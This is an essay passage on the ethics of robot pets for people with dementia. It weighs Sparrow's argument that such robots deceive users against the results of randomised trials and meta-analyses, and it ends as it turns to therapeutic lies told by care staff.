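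Sparrow adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick to argue that illusory experiences are worthless. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He gave three reasons for not plugging in for life. People want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank can hardly be. Finally, living in a man-made world would cut them off from anything deeper.

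In Sparrow's version, a family connects its grandparents to a virtual reality device. The grandparents believe they are going to parties, ballroom dances and ski slopes, when they are lying in a drab nursing home room with little human contact. They are overjoyed, and might choose to stay connected even if they learned the truth. Sparrow expects few people to find this acceptable, and infers that illusory experiences "do not count for anything in a human life".

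One reaction is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the story contains other things to dislike. Nobody asked the grandparents, hardly anyone visits them, and the machine has taken over their entire lives. Suppose instead that a grandmother asks for the device, sees her family every morning, and uses it to ski for an hour after lunch. Most people would probably find this much less troubling, though the skiing is still an illusion. Or suppose that the grandparents have been happily skiing for three years and someone proposes to unplug them. If illusory experiences have no value, they would lose nothing of value by being unplugged, which is hard to believe.

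Nozick's reasons are also stronger for people who have a better alternative. Anyone who refuses the tank can go and make a real friend. The grandparents can't ski, and Joan can't have Monty back. If she didn't believe in the cat, she would mostly spend the afternoon trying the front door. She would be missing much more if the home could offer her an hour with a visitor or a real animal instead.

In *First, They Came for the Old and Demented*, Sætra (2020) worries that if a rise in reported happiness is enough to justify giving a robot seal to a resident with dementia, it also seems to justify robot companions for children and lonely adults, and eventually an experience machine for everyone. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that only happiness matters. Others can justify the seal without accepting the later steps, because a child in the machine would lose the chance to learn,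 act and make friends, much of which Joan has already lost.

Sparrow makes a similar point about drugs in a footnote. He says that if it doesn't matter whether happiness rests on an accurate view of the world, it would be simpler to give lonely old people high doses of antidepressants, opiates or other "happy pills" than to develop expensive robots for them. The practical comparison is now weak, because robotic cats have become cheap and the drugs for agitation are risky.

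The philosophical point still holds, because we can imagine a pill with no side effects. Someone who cares only about contentment has no reason to prefer the cat to this pill. Many people would prefer the cat, perhaps because Joan does things with it, such as stroking it, talking to it and remembering Monty. But the pill is less deceptive in one way, since it can cheer her up without giving her a false belief about what is on her lap. Sparrow seems to object to robot pets for two reasons, that the contentment has no worthwhile source and that it depends on a falsehood, and only the first applies to the pill.

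### Whether the benefits require a mistake

In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott challenges the starting assumption that robots have no experiences. He sees no reason in principle why machines could not share psychological capacities with humans, and thinks the distinction between real and artificial capacities may turn out to be baseless. Sparrow accepts that his own argument would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality, and says there would then be nothing wrong with befriending it. But Joan's robot cat purrs because a sensor detects her hand, and nobody in this dispute claims that it feels anything.

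It is much less clear whether the benefits depend on mistaking the robot for something that has feelings. Sparrow himself accepts that a robot pet could give its owner something to talk about with other people, and that a soft, warm one might relax them. Neither benefit requires the owner to be mistaken about the robot. But he holds that the benefits of love and companionship require people to believe the pet loves them back. When they insist that they know it is a robot, he concludes that they subconsciously believe it loves them. This conclusion is rather hasty, since an alief would produce the feeling without any such belief.

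*How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* (Weber-Guskar, 2021) offers another explanation, that users may be moved by a machine's apparent affection without being deceived. Its example is Cheng, a man with a job and friends who lives with a hologram called Azuma. Azuma asks how he slept and sends messages saying it is looking forward to his return. Cheng knows how the product works, but he may imagine that Azuma likes him, as people at the cinema imagine that the characters are real.

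Weber-Guskar sees problems with the comparison to fiction. A film takes its audience out of their daily routine for a couple of hours, whereas Cheng lives with Azuma for years. Azuma also does what Cheng asks, while readers can't change what Anna Karenina does. Imagining like this all day, every day, may be hard to distinguish from self-delusion. Weber-Guskar adds that self-delusion may not be so bad, because people who delude themselves still know the truth in some way and may live better than if they faced it and were unhappy.

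The fullest comparison with fiction is in Rodogno's *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (2016). It starts from the paradox of fiction, three statements that each look true but cannot all be: readers pity Anna Karenina, people pity only those they believe to exist, and readers do not believe that Anna Karenina exists. In the Japanese-language paper *A Fictional Approach to Social Robot Ethics* (2022), the science-fiction writer Kusano explains that Rodogno rejects the second statement, arguing that people can feel real emotions about things they know to be unreal, in a "non-serious" mode of thought that they keep apart from their other beliefs.

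If this also describes people who coo at a robot seal, they are not misrepresenting anything, and the charge of sentimentality fails. Rodogno asks critics who still find such feelings irrational why they object to fondness for a robot when nobody sees anything wrong with crying over a novel. Sweeney's *Social Robots* similarly treats attachment to robots as a natural extension of people's attachment to fictional characters, and one that enriches their lives.

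Kusano objects that fiction is a poor model when the user does not know that it is fiction. A reader can look up from the page, and a film has a screen around it, but a robot moves around in the same room as its owner with nothing to mark where the story stops, so a mistaken feeling may go uncorrected. A blog post, *Robot friends* (2016), applies the same argument to care homes, where lonely and impaired residents would find it hard to tell a friend from a good imitation. In a discussion group run by the cognitive scientist Ipke Wachsmuth, one student said that people enjoy being deceived, for instance by an exciting film. Another replied that allowing oneself to be deceived is different from deceiving someone else.

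The comparison with fiction therefore applies to Joan when she remarks that the cat is heavy for a toy and goes on stroking it, but not at teatime, when she wants someone to feed Monty. This limits Rodogno's reply, which covers only people who know what they are holding, and they least need protection. It also limits Sparrow's argument, because many people with dementia do know, at least some of the time, and still enjoy the robot.

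### Whether feelings for a machine are worth anything

Sparrow says that contact with a robot pet will not increase the wellbeing of a socially isolated older person, but he concedes in a footnote that experiences from a misconceived relationship may have benefits other than those of a normal relationship of that kind. The footnote's claim is much easier to defend, because Joan may still get something from the robot even though she doesn't get what she used to get from Monty.

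He also groups together different kinds of unworthy object when he says that love and respect are not goods if people direct them at something evil, callous or worthless. Devotion to an evil man can corrupt the devoted person and hurt others. A robotic cat is merely empty, and fondness for it seems closer to fondness for an old coat than to devotion to an evil man.

Affection also does not always need to be returned. Weber-Guskar points out that parents love a newborn baby who has no comparable feelings for them, and that a parakeet may have none for its owner. But babies and parakeets can feel something, so these examples do not fully apply to robots. Weber-Guskar addresses this difference by asking what an emotion is about. One of her characters, Karen, keeps a robot dinosaur and is so upset when a visiting child breaks it that she does not want another. It would not be appropriate for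 Karen to be happy because the dinosaur is happy, since it never is, but she can appropriately be happy because it moves its tail and makes funny sounds when she plays with it.

This distinction fits Joan's afternoon better than Sparrow's all-or-nothing verdict. Her pleasure in the purr and the fur is appropriate. Her memories of the real Monty are genuine, whatever prompted them. Her belief that the cat is pleased to see her is false, and so is her worry that it is hungry. Kerruish (2016), in *Perception, Imagination and Affect in Human–Robot Relationships*, would look at how the feelings fit into the rest of a person's life, not whether they are authentic. That seems a good guide to what a care home should watch for, such as whether Joan shows the cat to other residents or sits up at night worrying about it. It doesn't settle whether her mistake matters when everything else goes well.

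Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, goes further, claiming that care need not be genuine to do someone good. Doctors and nurses learn to keep emotional distance from their patients so that the work does not overwhelm them, and the patients still benefit. Wachsmuth adds, much as Danaher does, that other people's feelings are hidden from us too. So a robot that only behaves as if it cares may be good enough to help provide care, supervised by human staff.

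The comparison is persuasive for tasks. If a machine could dress Joan gently and let her set the pace, she might lose little from its lack of sympathy, and Wachsmuth quotes an acquaintance who would rather have a robot's help with dressing than be naked in front of a nurse. The comparison is less persuasive for companionship, where being cared about is a large part of what people want. Even a detached nurse will notice when Joan is in pain and do something about it, but the robot cat will not. Wachsmuth suggests that worries about deception would ease if the people concerned did not seem affected by it. That would be fair evidence of how they feel, but it would not answer Sparrow's objection, since he never denied that the grandparents in the machine would feel wonderful.

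### Three theories of wellbeing

Much of this stems from a disagreement about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory. Hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain matter. Desire theories hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

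A hedonist would say that Joan's afternoon with the cat is good for her if it contains more pleasure and less distress than she would otherwise have had. Her false belief matters only through its effects, so if she frets about Monty's supper, or bursts into tears when someone tells her that he is a machine, that distress counts against the afternoon. Many people who work with residents reason in a similar way. In the interview study *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals and managers paid more attention to how the robots affected residents' wellbeing than to the deception, and saw a realistic appearance as an advantage.

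On a desire theory, the answer depends on what Joan wants. If she wants something soft to hold that responds to her, she has it, but if she wants Monty, she doesn't. Believing that she has Monty makes no difference, because on most versions of the theory a desire must actually be fulfilled, not just seem to be. This is why the theory can explain what is wrong with the experience machine. But Joan may have no settled view of what is on her lap, and then it may also be unsettled whether she is getting what she wants.

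Some desire theorists handle false beliefs by asking what a person would want if she knew the facts. By this test, a woman who would push the cat away on learning that it was a toy gains less from it than one who would laugh and keep stroking it. Sparrow rejects the test, at least for his grandparents, because he objects to the machine even if they know what it is and choose to stay. What Joan wanted before her illness may also matter, including her convictions about what gives her life its value, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called critical interests.

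Sparrow's own view is closest to an objective list theory, since he finds that a robot cannot supply the goods essential to a fully realised human life. But most such lists also include pleasure. By that kind of list, Joan gains some pleasure, no friendship, and a false belief about a cat. That may well be better for her than pacing the corridor, which offers her neither friendship nor knowledge. Sparrow's verdict requires the further claim that pleasure counts only when its object deserves it, and even that would exclude only her pleasure in being loved, not her enjoyment of the fur and the purr.

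An objective list can also support using the robot. Koh and colleagues appeal to the capability approach, on which how well people are doing depends on what they are able to do and be, and everyone should reach a threshold of certain core capabilities. A robot pet counts as enabling if it helps someone with dementia talk to other people when they otherwise could not. Koh and colleagues still advise carers to introduce the pet as a robot.

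All three theories allow that Joan's afternoon is good in some ways and lacking in others, though for the hedonist it is lacking only if the illusion leads to distress or keeps her from something she would enjoy more. The theories disagree sharply about a resident who believes every day that a robot loves her, never learns the truth and is never unhappy. Hedonism implies that she loses nothing. The other two theories allow that she loses something real, but neither implies that the loss outweighs her happiness.

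### A duty for someone who cannot carry it out

In a 2012 reply to Sparrow, the philosopher Russell Blackford questions how demanding a duty to see the world accurately can be. He agrees that something is seriously wrong with a life lived in ignorance of important, unwelcome truths. But some misapprehension may be necessary for health and success, and it is unclear how insistent people should be about the truth. Blackford thinks that sentimentality about a robot pet resembles the small indulgences people already allow themselves, and that an honest person can have a few of them.

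This is a good answer on behalf of an owner like Karen. It is also less of a disagreement than it seems, because Sparrow calls the duty weak. Others often drop that qualification when they repeat the argument. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), for example, summarises a later paper that Sparrow wrote with Linda Sparrow and gives the premise simply as a moral duty to perceive the world accurately.

Neither Sparrow's argument nor Blackford's reply fits Joan very well. Both concern people who could see the truth and let themselves forget it. Sparrow expected most owners to be consciously aware that their pet was a robot. At teatime, Joan can no longer check whether her cat is one. It makes little sense to say that people ought to do what they cannot, so she has no duty then to recognise the cat as a machine, and she is not indulging herself by failing to. On a good morning, when she might be able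 to work it out, a weak duty would require at most that she not resist the truth if it occurs to her.

In the later paper *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow argues that treating a robot kindly is at best morally neutral, because virtue requires attention to the difference between representation and reality. He makes an exception for the rare case in which someone might be forgiven for mistaking the robot for a real animal or person, where a spontaneous kindness may be virtuous. This case is less rare on a dementia ward. Sætra describes a Norwegian television report in which an old man was convinced that the robot seal Paro was a real animal, and comforted it when the reporter suggested that it wasn't. By Sparrow's later standard, this may have been an act of real kindness, even though there was nobody to receive it. In a reply to Sparrow, *Does kindness towards robots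 lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue.

Joan's duty to see the world accurately does not pass to her son when she can no longer carry it out, just as he would not have to exercise for her if she owed it to herself to exercise. But the reason behind the duty might pass to him. If seeing the world accurately is good for Joan, the people around her have some reason to help her do it, or at least not to make it harder. How strong that reason is depends on how accurately she can still see the world and what doing so would do for her. Telling her that the cat is a toy may upset her for an hour, even if she remembers it for only ten minutes.

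### What remains of the charge against designers

If Joan has no duty to see the cat for what it is, its designers cannot be guilty of encouraging her to neglect one, so the charge against them needs another basis. They may have harmed her, but that depends on whether her happy mistake is bad for her, and the case for saying so is weaker than Sparrow believed. Or they may have violated a right, as Sætra argues. Sætra adds a right not to be deceived to Nozick's list of side constraints, which are individual rights that nobody may override just to increase total happiness. Joan keeps such a right after she can no longer notice violations of it, so the charge would hold even if the cat did her only good.

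Joan's incapacity might make the designers' position worse. *Robot friends* quotes Aristotle's remark that a man who deceives himself about a friendship must blame himself, but has a just complaint if the other person deceived him by pretence. Nobody can say that Joan should have known better. Fussi (2023), in *Affective Responses to Embodied Intelligence*, argues that the social robot industry often targets the people least equipped to reflect on what a machine is, including children, isolated old people and those with cognitive impairments. If a maker chooses these customers because they are easy to fool, it exploits them, whether or not the illusion is good for them.

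A more innocent explanation is that these are also the people who most need comfort. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) reports that a company called Tombot wants the FDA to approve its robotic dog Jennie as a treatment for people with dementia. The article fiercely attacks robot dogs, but it accepts that a doll, a stuffed animal or a robot dog can help someone with advanced dementia by giving them an object to care for. A company in Tombot's position can hardly deny foreseeing that some of its customers will take the dog for a real one. Sparrow thought that foresight might be enough to make the sale wrong, which was easier to accept when he could also say that the customer gained nothing. If some residents gain a good deal, foreseeing their mistake seems more like a doctor foreseeing a side effect. The maker then has a reason to reduce the harm and to be open with families,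 but not necessarily a reason to stop selling the dog.

Sparrow is stricter with people who give the robots, and his rule applies to Joan's son. The son may give her the cat as a toy, like a spinning top, but he wrongs her if he foresees that she will treat it as a pet. Once he has heard her call it Monty, he can foresee this every afternoon. Sparrow does not say what the son should do next. If he takes the cat away, she will lose a false belief, but she will probably start trying the front door again.

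## How much contentment robots produce in trials

Joan's son is sure that the cat keeps her away from the front door. He may be right, but he may also have bought it during a good week for her, or she may have settled because he had begun to visit more often. A randomised trial can separate these possibilities because it assigns robots by chance and compares people who get one with people who don't. Researchers have run about ten such trials in dementia care since 2015. The trials suggest that robot pets calm people slightly, and that a soft toy might have much of the same effect.

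### Measuring contentment from outside

Most trials judge contentment by what other people can see, because asking people whether they are content works for some with mild dementia but less often in the later stages. In *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues (2022) asked residents in Cornwall three questions about loneliness, but too few answered for the results to be usable.

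In one method, researchers film a resident for a fixed time, and trained coders mark how long the person shows pleasure, anger, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion, and how long they look at the robot or talk to it. Good coders agree closely on what they see, but they may agree that a resident is smiling without knowing whether the smile means contentment. They can also see whether a robot seal is present, which could bias their coding. The film covers only a few minutes of the resident's week.

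Staff ratings cover more time. The best-known scale for agitation is the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory. Its short form lists 14 kinds of agitated behaviour, and a care worker rates from 1 to 5 how often the resident showed each one in the past two weeks, so totals run from 14 to 70. Joan's shouting and her attempts to leave by the front door would raise her total. A low total doesn't establish that a resident is content, because someone who is miserable but quiet could score 14. The Neuropsychiatric Inventory gives separate scores for agitation and other symptoms, such as delusions, depression, anxiety and apathy. The staff who fill in these forms usually know which residents have a robot, and may hope that it is working.

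### The Australian trial of Paro

The largest trial used both methods. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities in Queensland. They assigned each facility to one of three groups, because residents in the same building would probably have encountered each other's seals. In nine facilities, 138 residents received Paro. In ten, 140 residents received a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which the researchers called the plush toy. In the other nine, 137 residents received usual care.

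A research assistant brought the robotic seal to each resident three afternoons a week for ten weeks, introduced it with the same script, left, and came back for it after 15 minutes. In most earlier studies someone stayed to encourage the resident, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the helper caused the effect. The assistants filmed everyone before the trial began, then in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended. For residents with a seal, the film covered the 15 minutes before they received it and the 15 minutes with it, and the score was the change from the first period to the second.

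The published results are easy to misread because the paper prints the upper limit of each 95% confidence interval first, and because a positive number favours Paro for some outcomes while a negative number does for others. The table below gives the intervals in brackets, with the lower limit first. Each interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the trial could not rule out that there was no difference. The video scores appear to be percentages of the recorded time, in which case one point is about nine seconds of a session.

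| | Plush toy compared with usual care | Paro compared with plush toy | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | | 13.06 more (9.06 to 17.05) | |
| Talking positively | | 3.61 more (0.81 to 6.40) | |
| Pleasure | 0.32 more (−0.45 to 1.10) | 0.79 more (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 more (0.29 to 1.94) |
| No visible emotion | 3.58 less (1.26 to 5.91) | 0.50 more (−1.86 to 2.86) | 3.09 less (0.45 to 5.72) |
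| Agitation on video | 2.05 less (−0.48 to 4.57) | 1.28 less (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 less (0.86 to 5.79) |
| Agitation rated by staff | 0.90 less (−4.11 to 5.92) | 0.99 less (−3.78 to 5.76) | 1.89 less (−2.02 to 5.81) |

The first column shows the estimated effect of a plush seal, the second shows the added effect of movement and sound, and the third is their sum, apart from rounding. The plush seal accounts for 2.05 of the 3.33 points for agitation on video, or about three fifths, but less than a third of the effect on pleasure. The toy did at least as well as the robot at replacing blank expressions with some emotion. These shares are rough because the intervals are wide. The data are consistent with the robot calming people much more than the toy does, or slightly less.

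On these main outcomes, Paro beat the plush toy only at holding attention. Residents looked at Paro for about two minutes longer per session and talked for about half a minute longer. The direct comparison between the two, in the middle column, leaves open whether Paro gives more pleasure than the toy. Only Paro beat usual care on pleasure, but that does not show that it beats the toy.

In the first column, some of the apparent effect of a soft object may come from a short visit. Residents in both seal groups had a visitor who brought them the seal and spoke to them, while those in usual care had only someone with a camera.

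The headline figures probably understate the differences by week 10. The figures for mood and for agitation on video average the difference in week 10 with the difference at the start, before any resident had been given a seal. In week 10, Paro residents showed 6.05 points less agitation than those in usual care (1.44 to 10.66), nearly double the headline figure. The part attributable to the plush toy also rises, to 4.84 points, which leaves 1.21 for the robotics.

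Paro's advantage in pleasure depended on novelty. In the first week, it gave clearly more pleasure than the plush toy, by 5.51 points (2.95 to 8.06). The gap shrank to 1.62 by week 5 and 1.20 by week 10, and the researchers could not distinguish either figure from zero. Participants looked at Paro more than at the plush toy throughout. By week 15, with the seals gone, almost no effect remained. Moyle and colleagues also saw a little more anger in the Paro group in weeks 1 and 5, mostly for reasons such as an interrupted activity or the removal of the seal.

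Unlike the video, the staff ratings showed no reliable difference in agitation between any of the groups. Both results may be right, because they cover different periods. The video compares fifteen minutes with the seal to the fifteen minutes before it, while the ratings cover two weeks, during which the resident had the seal for a total of an hour and a half. Joan could be calm with her cat at three o'clock and back at the front door by four, so that she seemed better on video but not to the staff.

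Missing data is another possible explanation. Many care workers left the form blank or incomplete, especially in week 10, and the researchers filled the gaps with each resident's previous score, which tends to hide change. Their table of average ratings covers only 209 people, about half of those enrolled.

Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with little money could use a soft toy animal instead. This matters for the dispute about deception because carers in the Swedish study described earlier said that residents were more likely to take a robot pet for a real animal when it moved. If movement and sound add little calm, the false beliefs they encourage add little too. The trial does not show whether this is true, because the researchers did not record what anyone believed about the seal. Even when it was motionless, the seal had fur and a face, and some residents may have thought it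 was asleep.

At the start of the trial, most residents were sitting, wandering, lying down or asleep, with little to engage them. Looking at something for two more minutes and talking a little more may be worthwhile in itself for these residents, even if it doesn't make them calmer.

### Trials in Norway, the United States and England

Smaller trials have had more encouraging results, but each has a weakness that could explain them. In Norway, Jøranson's team studied 53 nursing home residents. Trained nurses led 27 of them in half-hour group sessions with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks, while the others received usual care. At follow-up, according to Kim and Jeon (2026) in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, the Paro group had improved by 5.5 points more than the others on an agitation scale (0.1 to 11.0) and by 3.9 points more on a depression scale (0.4 to 7.3). The confidence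 interval for agitation only just excludes zero. The residents who received usual care had no nurse-led group, so the improvement may have come from the company rather than the robot. According to Bradwell and colleagues, the Norwegian team thought that taking part had made staff more alert to improvements.

Quality of life did not improve reliably across the whole Norwegian sample, but it compared favorably among residents with severe dementia. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of dementia technology, reports that quality of life in this subgroup held steady and that residents used fewer psychotropic drugs, which include antipsychotics and sedatives.

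The American trial, by Petersen's team, also reported a fall in drug use. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a coin toss assigned 35 people to 20 minutes with Paro three times a week for 12 weeks, and 26 to standard care. Those with Paro used less psychoactive and pain medication. If this is right, it may be the most valuable result in the field, given the risks of the drugs. But doctors and nurses decide how much of these drugs a resident takes, and they almost certainly knew who had Paro. A doctor who expects Paro to work may cut a dose that the resident no longer needed anyway.

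The American mood results are harder to interpret. Kim and Jeon found that the published table calculates the change in anxiety by subtracting the score before from the score after, and shows a rise of 2.5 points with Paro and 0.55 without it. The depression scores follow the same pattern. Taken literally, the figures mean that the seal made people more anxious and more depressed. The abstract also reports that scores increased, but the conclusion describes less stress and anxiety. Kim and Jeon assumed that the numbers showed how far scores fell, which is probably what Petersen's team meant, and then checked how much their own results depended on that assumption.

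In the main trial of the Joy for All pets, in Cornwall, Bradwell and colleagues gave a robotic cat and a robotic dog to each of four care homes, while four other homes continued with usual care. Staff decided how to use the pets. Some residents had one for 15 minutes and others kept one all day and night. Over four months, the average score on the Neuropsychiatric Inventory fell from 19.2 to 9.6 in the homes with pets and rose from 16.6 to 19.4 in the others. Staff in the homes with pets also found residents' symptoms less disruptive to their work. Agitation fell in both groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in agitation, communication or challenging behaviour.

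Halving someone's symptoms would be a remarkable effect for a toy that costs little more than $100, and there are several reasons to doubt it. The people who scored the residents worked in the homes, knew who had the pets and had agreed to help with the study. The second round of scoring took place in May 2020, early in the pandemic. By then 15 of the 41 residents enrolled in the homes with pets had died, compared with 5 of the 42 in the other homes. The researchers looked into the deaths and found no sign that the robots were to blame. The deaths still distort the comparison, because the analysis covers only survivors and residents close to death are often getting worse. The statistical test also treated the 63 survivors as independent, although people in the same home share staff, routines and outbreaks.

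The researchers argue that the pets did not lose their novelty over eight months. Staff comments support this, and it does not quite contradict the Australian finding, because these residents could keep the cat, while the Australian residents saw a seal for only 15 minutes at a time. The pets may also have seemed to keep their novelty because only the keenest residents were still using them. Of the 81 residents for whom staff gave a verdict at the end, 22 had never interacted with a pet.

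These studies differ on who benefits most. In Cornwall, the residents who took to the pets had much more severe dementia than those who did not. The Norwegian gain in quality of life also occurred only in people with severe dementia. But a further analysis in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* found that residents who started with milder impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro, and its researchers advised against using the seal with very agitated people.

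### Why two reviews of the same evidence disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise trials. It converts each result to a common unit by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

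Fan and colleagues combined 12 papers and found that robots reduced agitation by 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56). That would be three or four points on the short Cohen-Mansfield scale, equivalent to three or four of its 14 behaviours each becoming one step less frequent. Anxiety also fell by about two points on a rating scale, but only two trials measured it, and one was the American trial with the puzzling signs. Quality of life did not change (0.05, −0.30 to 0.41), and neither depression nor neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly.

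By contrast, Kim and Jeon concluded in June 2026 that the evidence does not yet support using care robots routinely. They reviewed 34 trials, including some of talking robots for autistic children and hospital patients, and pooled 20 of them. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44; agitation did not.

The two reviews agree more than this suggests. Their estimates for agitation are nearly the same, 0.36 and 0.32, but the uncertainty around them differs. Fan and colleagues used a fixed-effect model whenever the trials' results looked similar enough. This model assumes that every trial measures the same effect and that results vary only by chance. With four small trials, results can look similar even when the true effects differ. Kim and Jeon allowed the true effect to vary between trials and applied a correction for the small number of trials. With four trials, the correction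 multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. Their interval for agitation ran from −0.07 to 0.71. With the usual multiplier, it would have run from about 0.08 to 0.56, and the result would have been significant.

Their categories differ too. Kim and Jeon counted the Norwegian and Australian agitation scores, and the American anxiety score, as measures of neuropsychiatric symptoms. Fan and colleagues did not, and found almost no effect on those symptoms. So the one significant result in the 2026 review, on neuropsychiatric symptoms, partly repeats the 2025 result on agitation and anxiety.

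The reviews may also have taken different numbers from the same trial. Kim and Jeon quote the Australian trial's headline figure for staff-rated agitation, a difference of 1.89 points. The difference at week 10 was 3.91 points (−0.46 to 8.27), and a reviewer who compared each group's change since the start, as Fan and colleagues did, would get a similar figure. The 2026 paper also misattributes two results in one paragraph, crediting the Norwegian agitation result to a Spanish trial and the Australian one to a trial in Hong Kong.

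### How to read a prediction interval

Suppose the manager of Joan's care home reads that robots reduce neuropsychiatric symptoms by 0.44 standard deviations. If that were the effect in her home, the average resident with a robot would be doing better than about two thirds of residents without one. Kim and Jeon give two ranges around this number. The confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.84, is for the average effect across all homes like those in the trials. The manager needs the prediction interval, which estimates the effect in a single home and runs from −0.42 to 1.30.

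The published range is wider because it combines two kinds of uncertainty. The average effect has a standard error of about 0.16, and the true effect varies from place to place with a standard deviation of about 0.30, perhaps because staff, residents and robots differ. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.34. Multiplying this by 2.57, the multiplier for six trials, gives about 0.86, so the range extends 0.86 either side of the average of 0.44.

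Since the range includes zero, the manager can't count on a benefit, and a robot might make things worse in her home. But most of the range lies above zero, and on the same assumptions, the chance that the true effect in her home is positive is roughly seven in eight.

Those assumptions are generous, because the calculation doesn't allow for flaws in the six trials. The largest effect, 1.05, comes from the Cornwall trial, where staff were unblinded and deaths were unequal between groups. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, the result was no longer significant in five of the six cases. Without the American trial, for example, the estimate was 0.40, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.91. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for everything else. The manager might reasonably try a robot pet and put it away if nobody seems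 to benefit.

### Loneliness and depression

Public agencies give loneliness as their main reason for handing out these devices, but few controlled trials have studied it, and fewer still involve people with dementia. *Digital bridges to social connection* (Hansen, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) found four robot trials published since 2022. Robot pets reduced loneliness by 1.17 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, but the estimate is very imprecise (interval 0.11 to 2.24). Conversational robots made no detectable difference (effect 0.08, interval −0.48 to 0.64).

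The result for robotic pets comes from two trials. One gave 120 older people in Taiwan with mild dementia either usual care or six group sessions with Paro, a robotic seal, which included discussion. The benefit was still present at four months, but a weekly discussion group might reduce loneliness even without the robot. The other trial lent a robotic cat to patients in Turkey during kidney dialysis. Their average age was 64, and the trial was not about dementia. The result for conversational robots is no more informative about a device like ElliQ, because one of its two trials tested a talking robot on 24 care home residents and the other tested a therapy chatbot on young adults in Poland.

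A hospital trial that Bradwell and colleagues describe compared robot pets with human visitors, a more demanding comparison because one would expect a person to be better company. Eighty older patients received a Joy for All pet, and 80 others had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Those with the pet were less lonely, had less delirium and fell less often. But they had the pets for their whole stay, and it is unclear whether any of the patients in the trial had dementia.

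Public programmes mostly rely on a weaker method, asking users whether they feel less lonely than before. Such surveys can show that people accept, keep and like a robot, and may reveal problems that a short trial would miss. They cannot show how much of the change the robot caused. People tend to join a programme when they are at their loneliest, and many would have felt somewhat better later anyway. Those who disliked the robot may have returned it and never seen the questionnaire. Others may be reluctant to sound ungrateful for a free robot, or may have benefited from the calls and visits that came with it.

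The Cornwall trial shows how much a study without a comparison group can overstate the effect of robot pets. Challenging behaviour fell by an average of 11.5 points in the homes with robot pets, but it also fell by 6.7 points over the same months in the homes without them. The difference between the two could easily have been due to chance.

*From Dogs to Robots* (Dai, Ting and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 trials in older adults to compare how Paro and live dogs affect depression. Dogs reduced depression by 2.04 standard deviations relative to no treatment (interval 1.04 to 3.03). The estimate for Paro was 1.21 (interval −0.38 to 2.79), so it may have had no effect. Both estimates are implausibly large, and the intervals overlap so much that dogs may not actually work better than Paro. Still, a home that could arrange dog visits has no good evidence that a robot would work as well.

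### What the scores leave out

None of these outcome measures records what residents believed the robot was. The Neuropsychiatric Inventory comes closest, because it includes a score for delusions. In Cornwall, that score fell from 1.57 to 0.19 in the homes with robot pets. In interviews, staff there mentioned 14 times that residents thought the pets were real, and they also described residents feeding them. Staff presumably did not count this belief as a delusion. If they had, the robots might have appeared to cause delusions, one of the symptoms they were supposed to relieve.

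The scores also don't measure consent. In Cornwall, 30 of the 83 residents agreed to take part themselves, and someone else agreed for the other 53. In Queensland, next of kin signed for residents who could not, and the research assistants also asked for a spoken yes at every session. A resident can say yes to holding a seal without knowing that it is a robot or that she is in a trial. Neither team reports asking what the residents would have thought of such a robot before they became ill.

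Joan would get the same score for pleasure whether she enjoyed the robot as a toy or believed she had Monty back. Her agitation score would be just as low if a care worker had kept her calm by telling her Monty had already had his supper.

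## Comforting lies told by staff and by talking robots

A care worker who tells Joan that Monty has already had his supper is telling a therapeutic lie, a falsehood told to a person with dementia for that person's benefit. Carers were telling such lies long before they had robot pets, often about relatives who had died. If those lies are acceptable, a small one about a cat's supper probably is too. But the robot gave the care worker something new to lie about, and a talking robot could tell such lies itself.

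### How often carers lie

Most people who work in dementia care admit to lying to patients. Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Dilemmas*, cite a British survey of care home staff in which 93.3% saw advantages in lying to residents and only 1.8% claimed never to do it. In an Italian survey, about one nurse in ten claimed never to lie to people with dementia. Even among British psychiatrists, who see these patients much less often, 69% had lied to them. *Therapeutic lying*, a survey of Brazilian speech and language therapists, found that most had used the technique too. They lied to calm people, to get them to eat or take medicine, and to stop them leaving the building.

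These figures depend on what people remember and on what they call a lie. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* (Murray, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) used observation instead. The lead researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England for people with moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours she recorded 250 lies by 63 staff members, or about three every four hours. She counted anything short of the whole truth, including "See you later alligator" and calling a former ship's engineer "Boss", so the rate is higher than it would be under most people's definition of a lie. But the largest category was blatant lies, which staff started themselves and stated as fact. One nurse gave a patient paracetamol and called it "a little drink". No patient's care plan mentioned any of the blatant lies, and staff often lied almost automatically.

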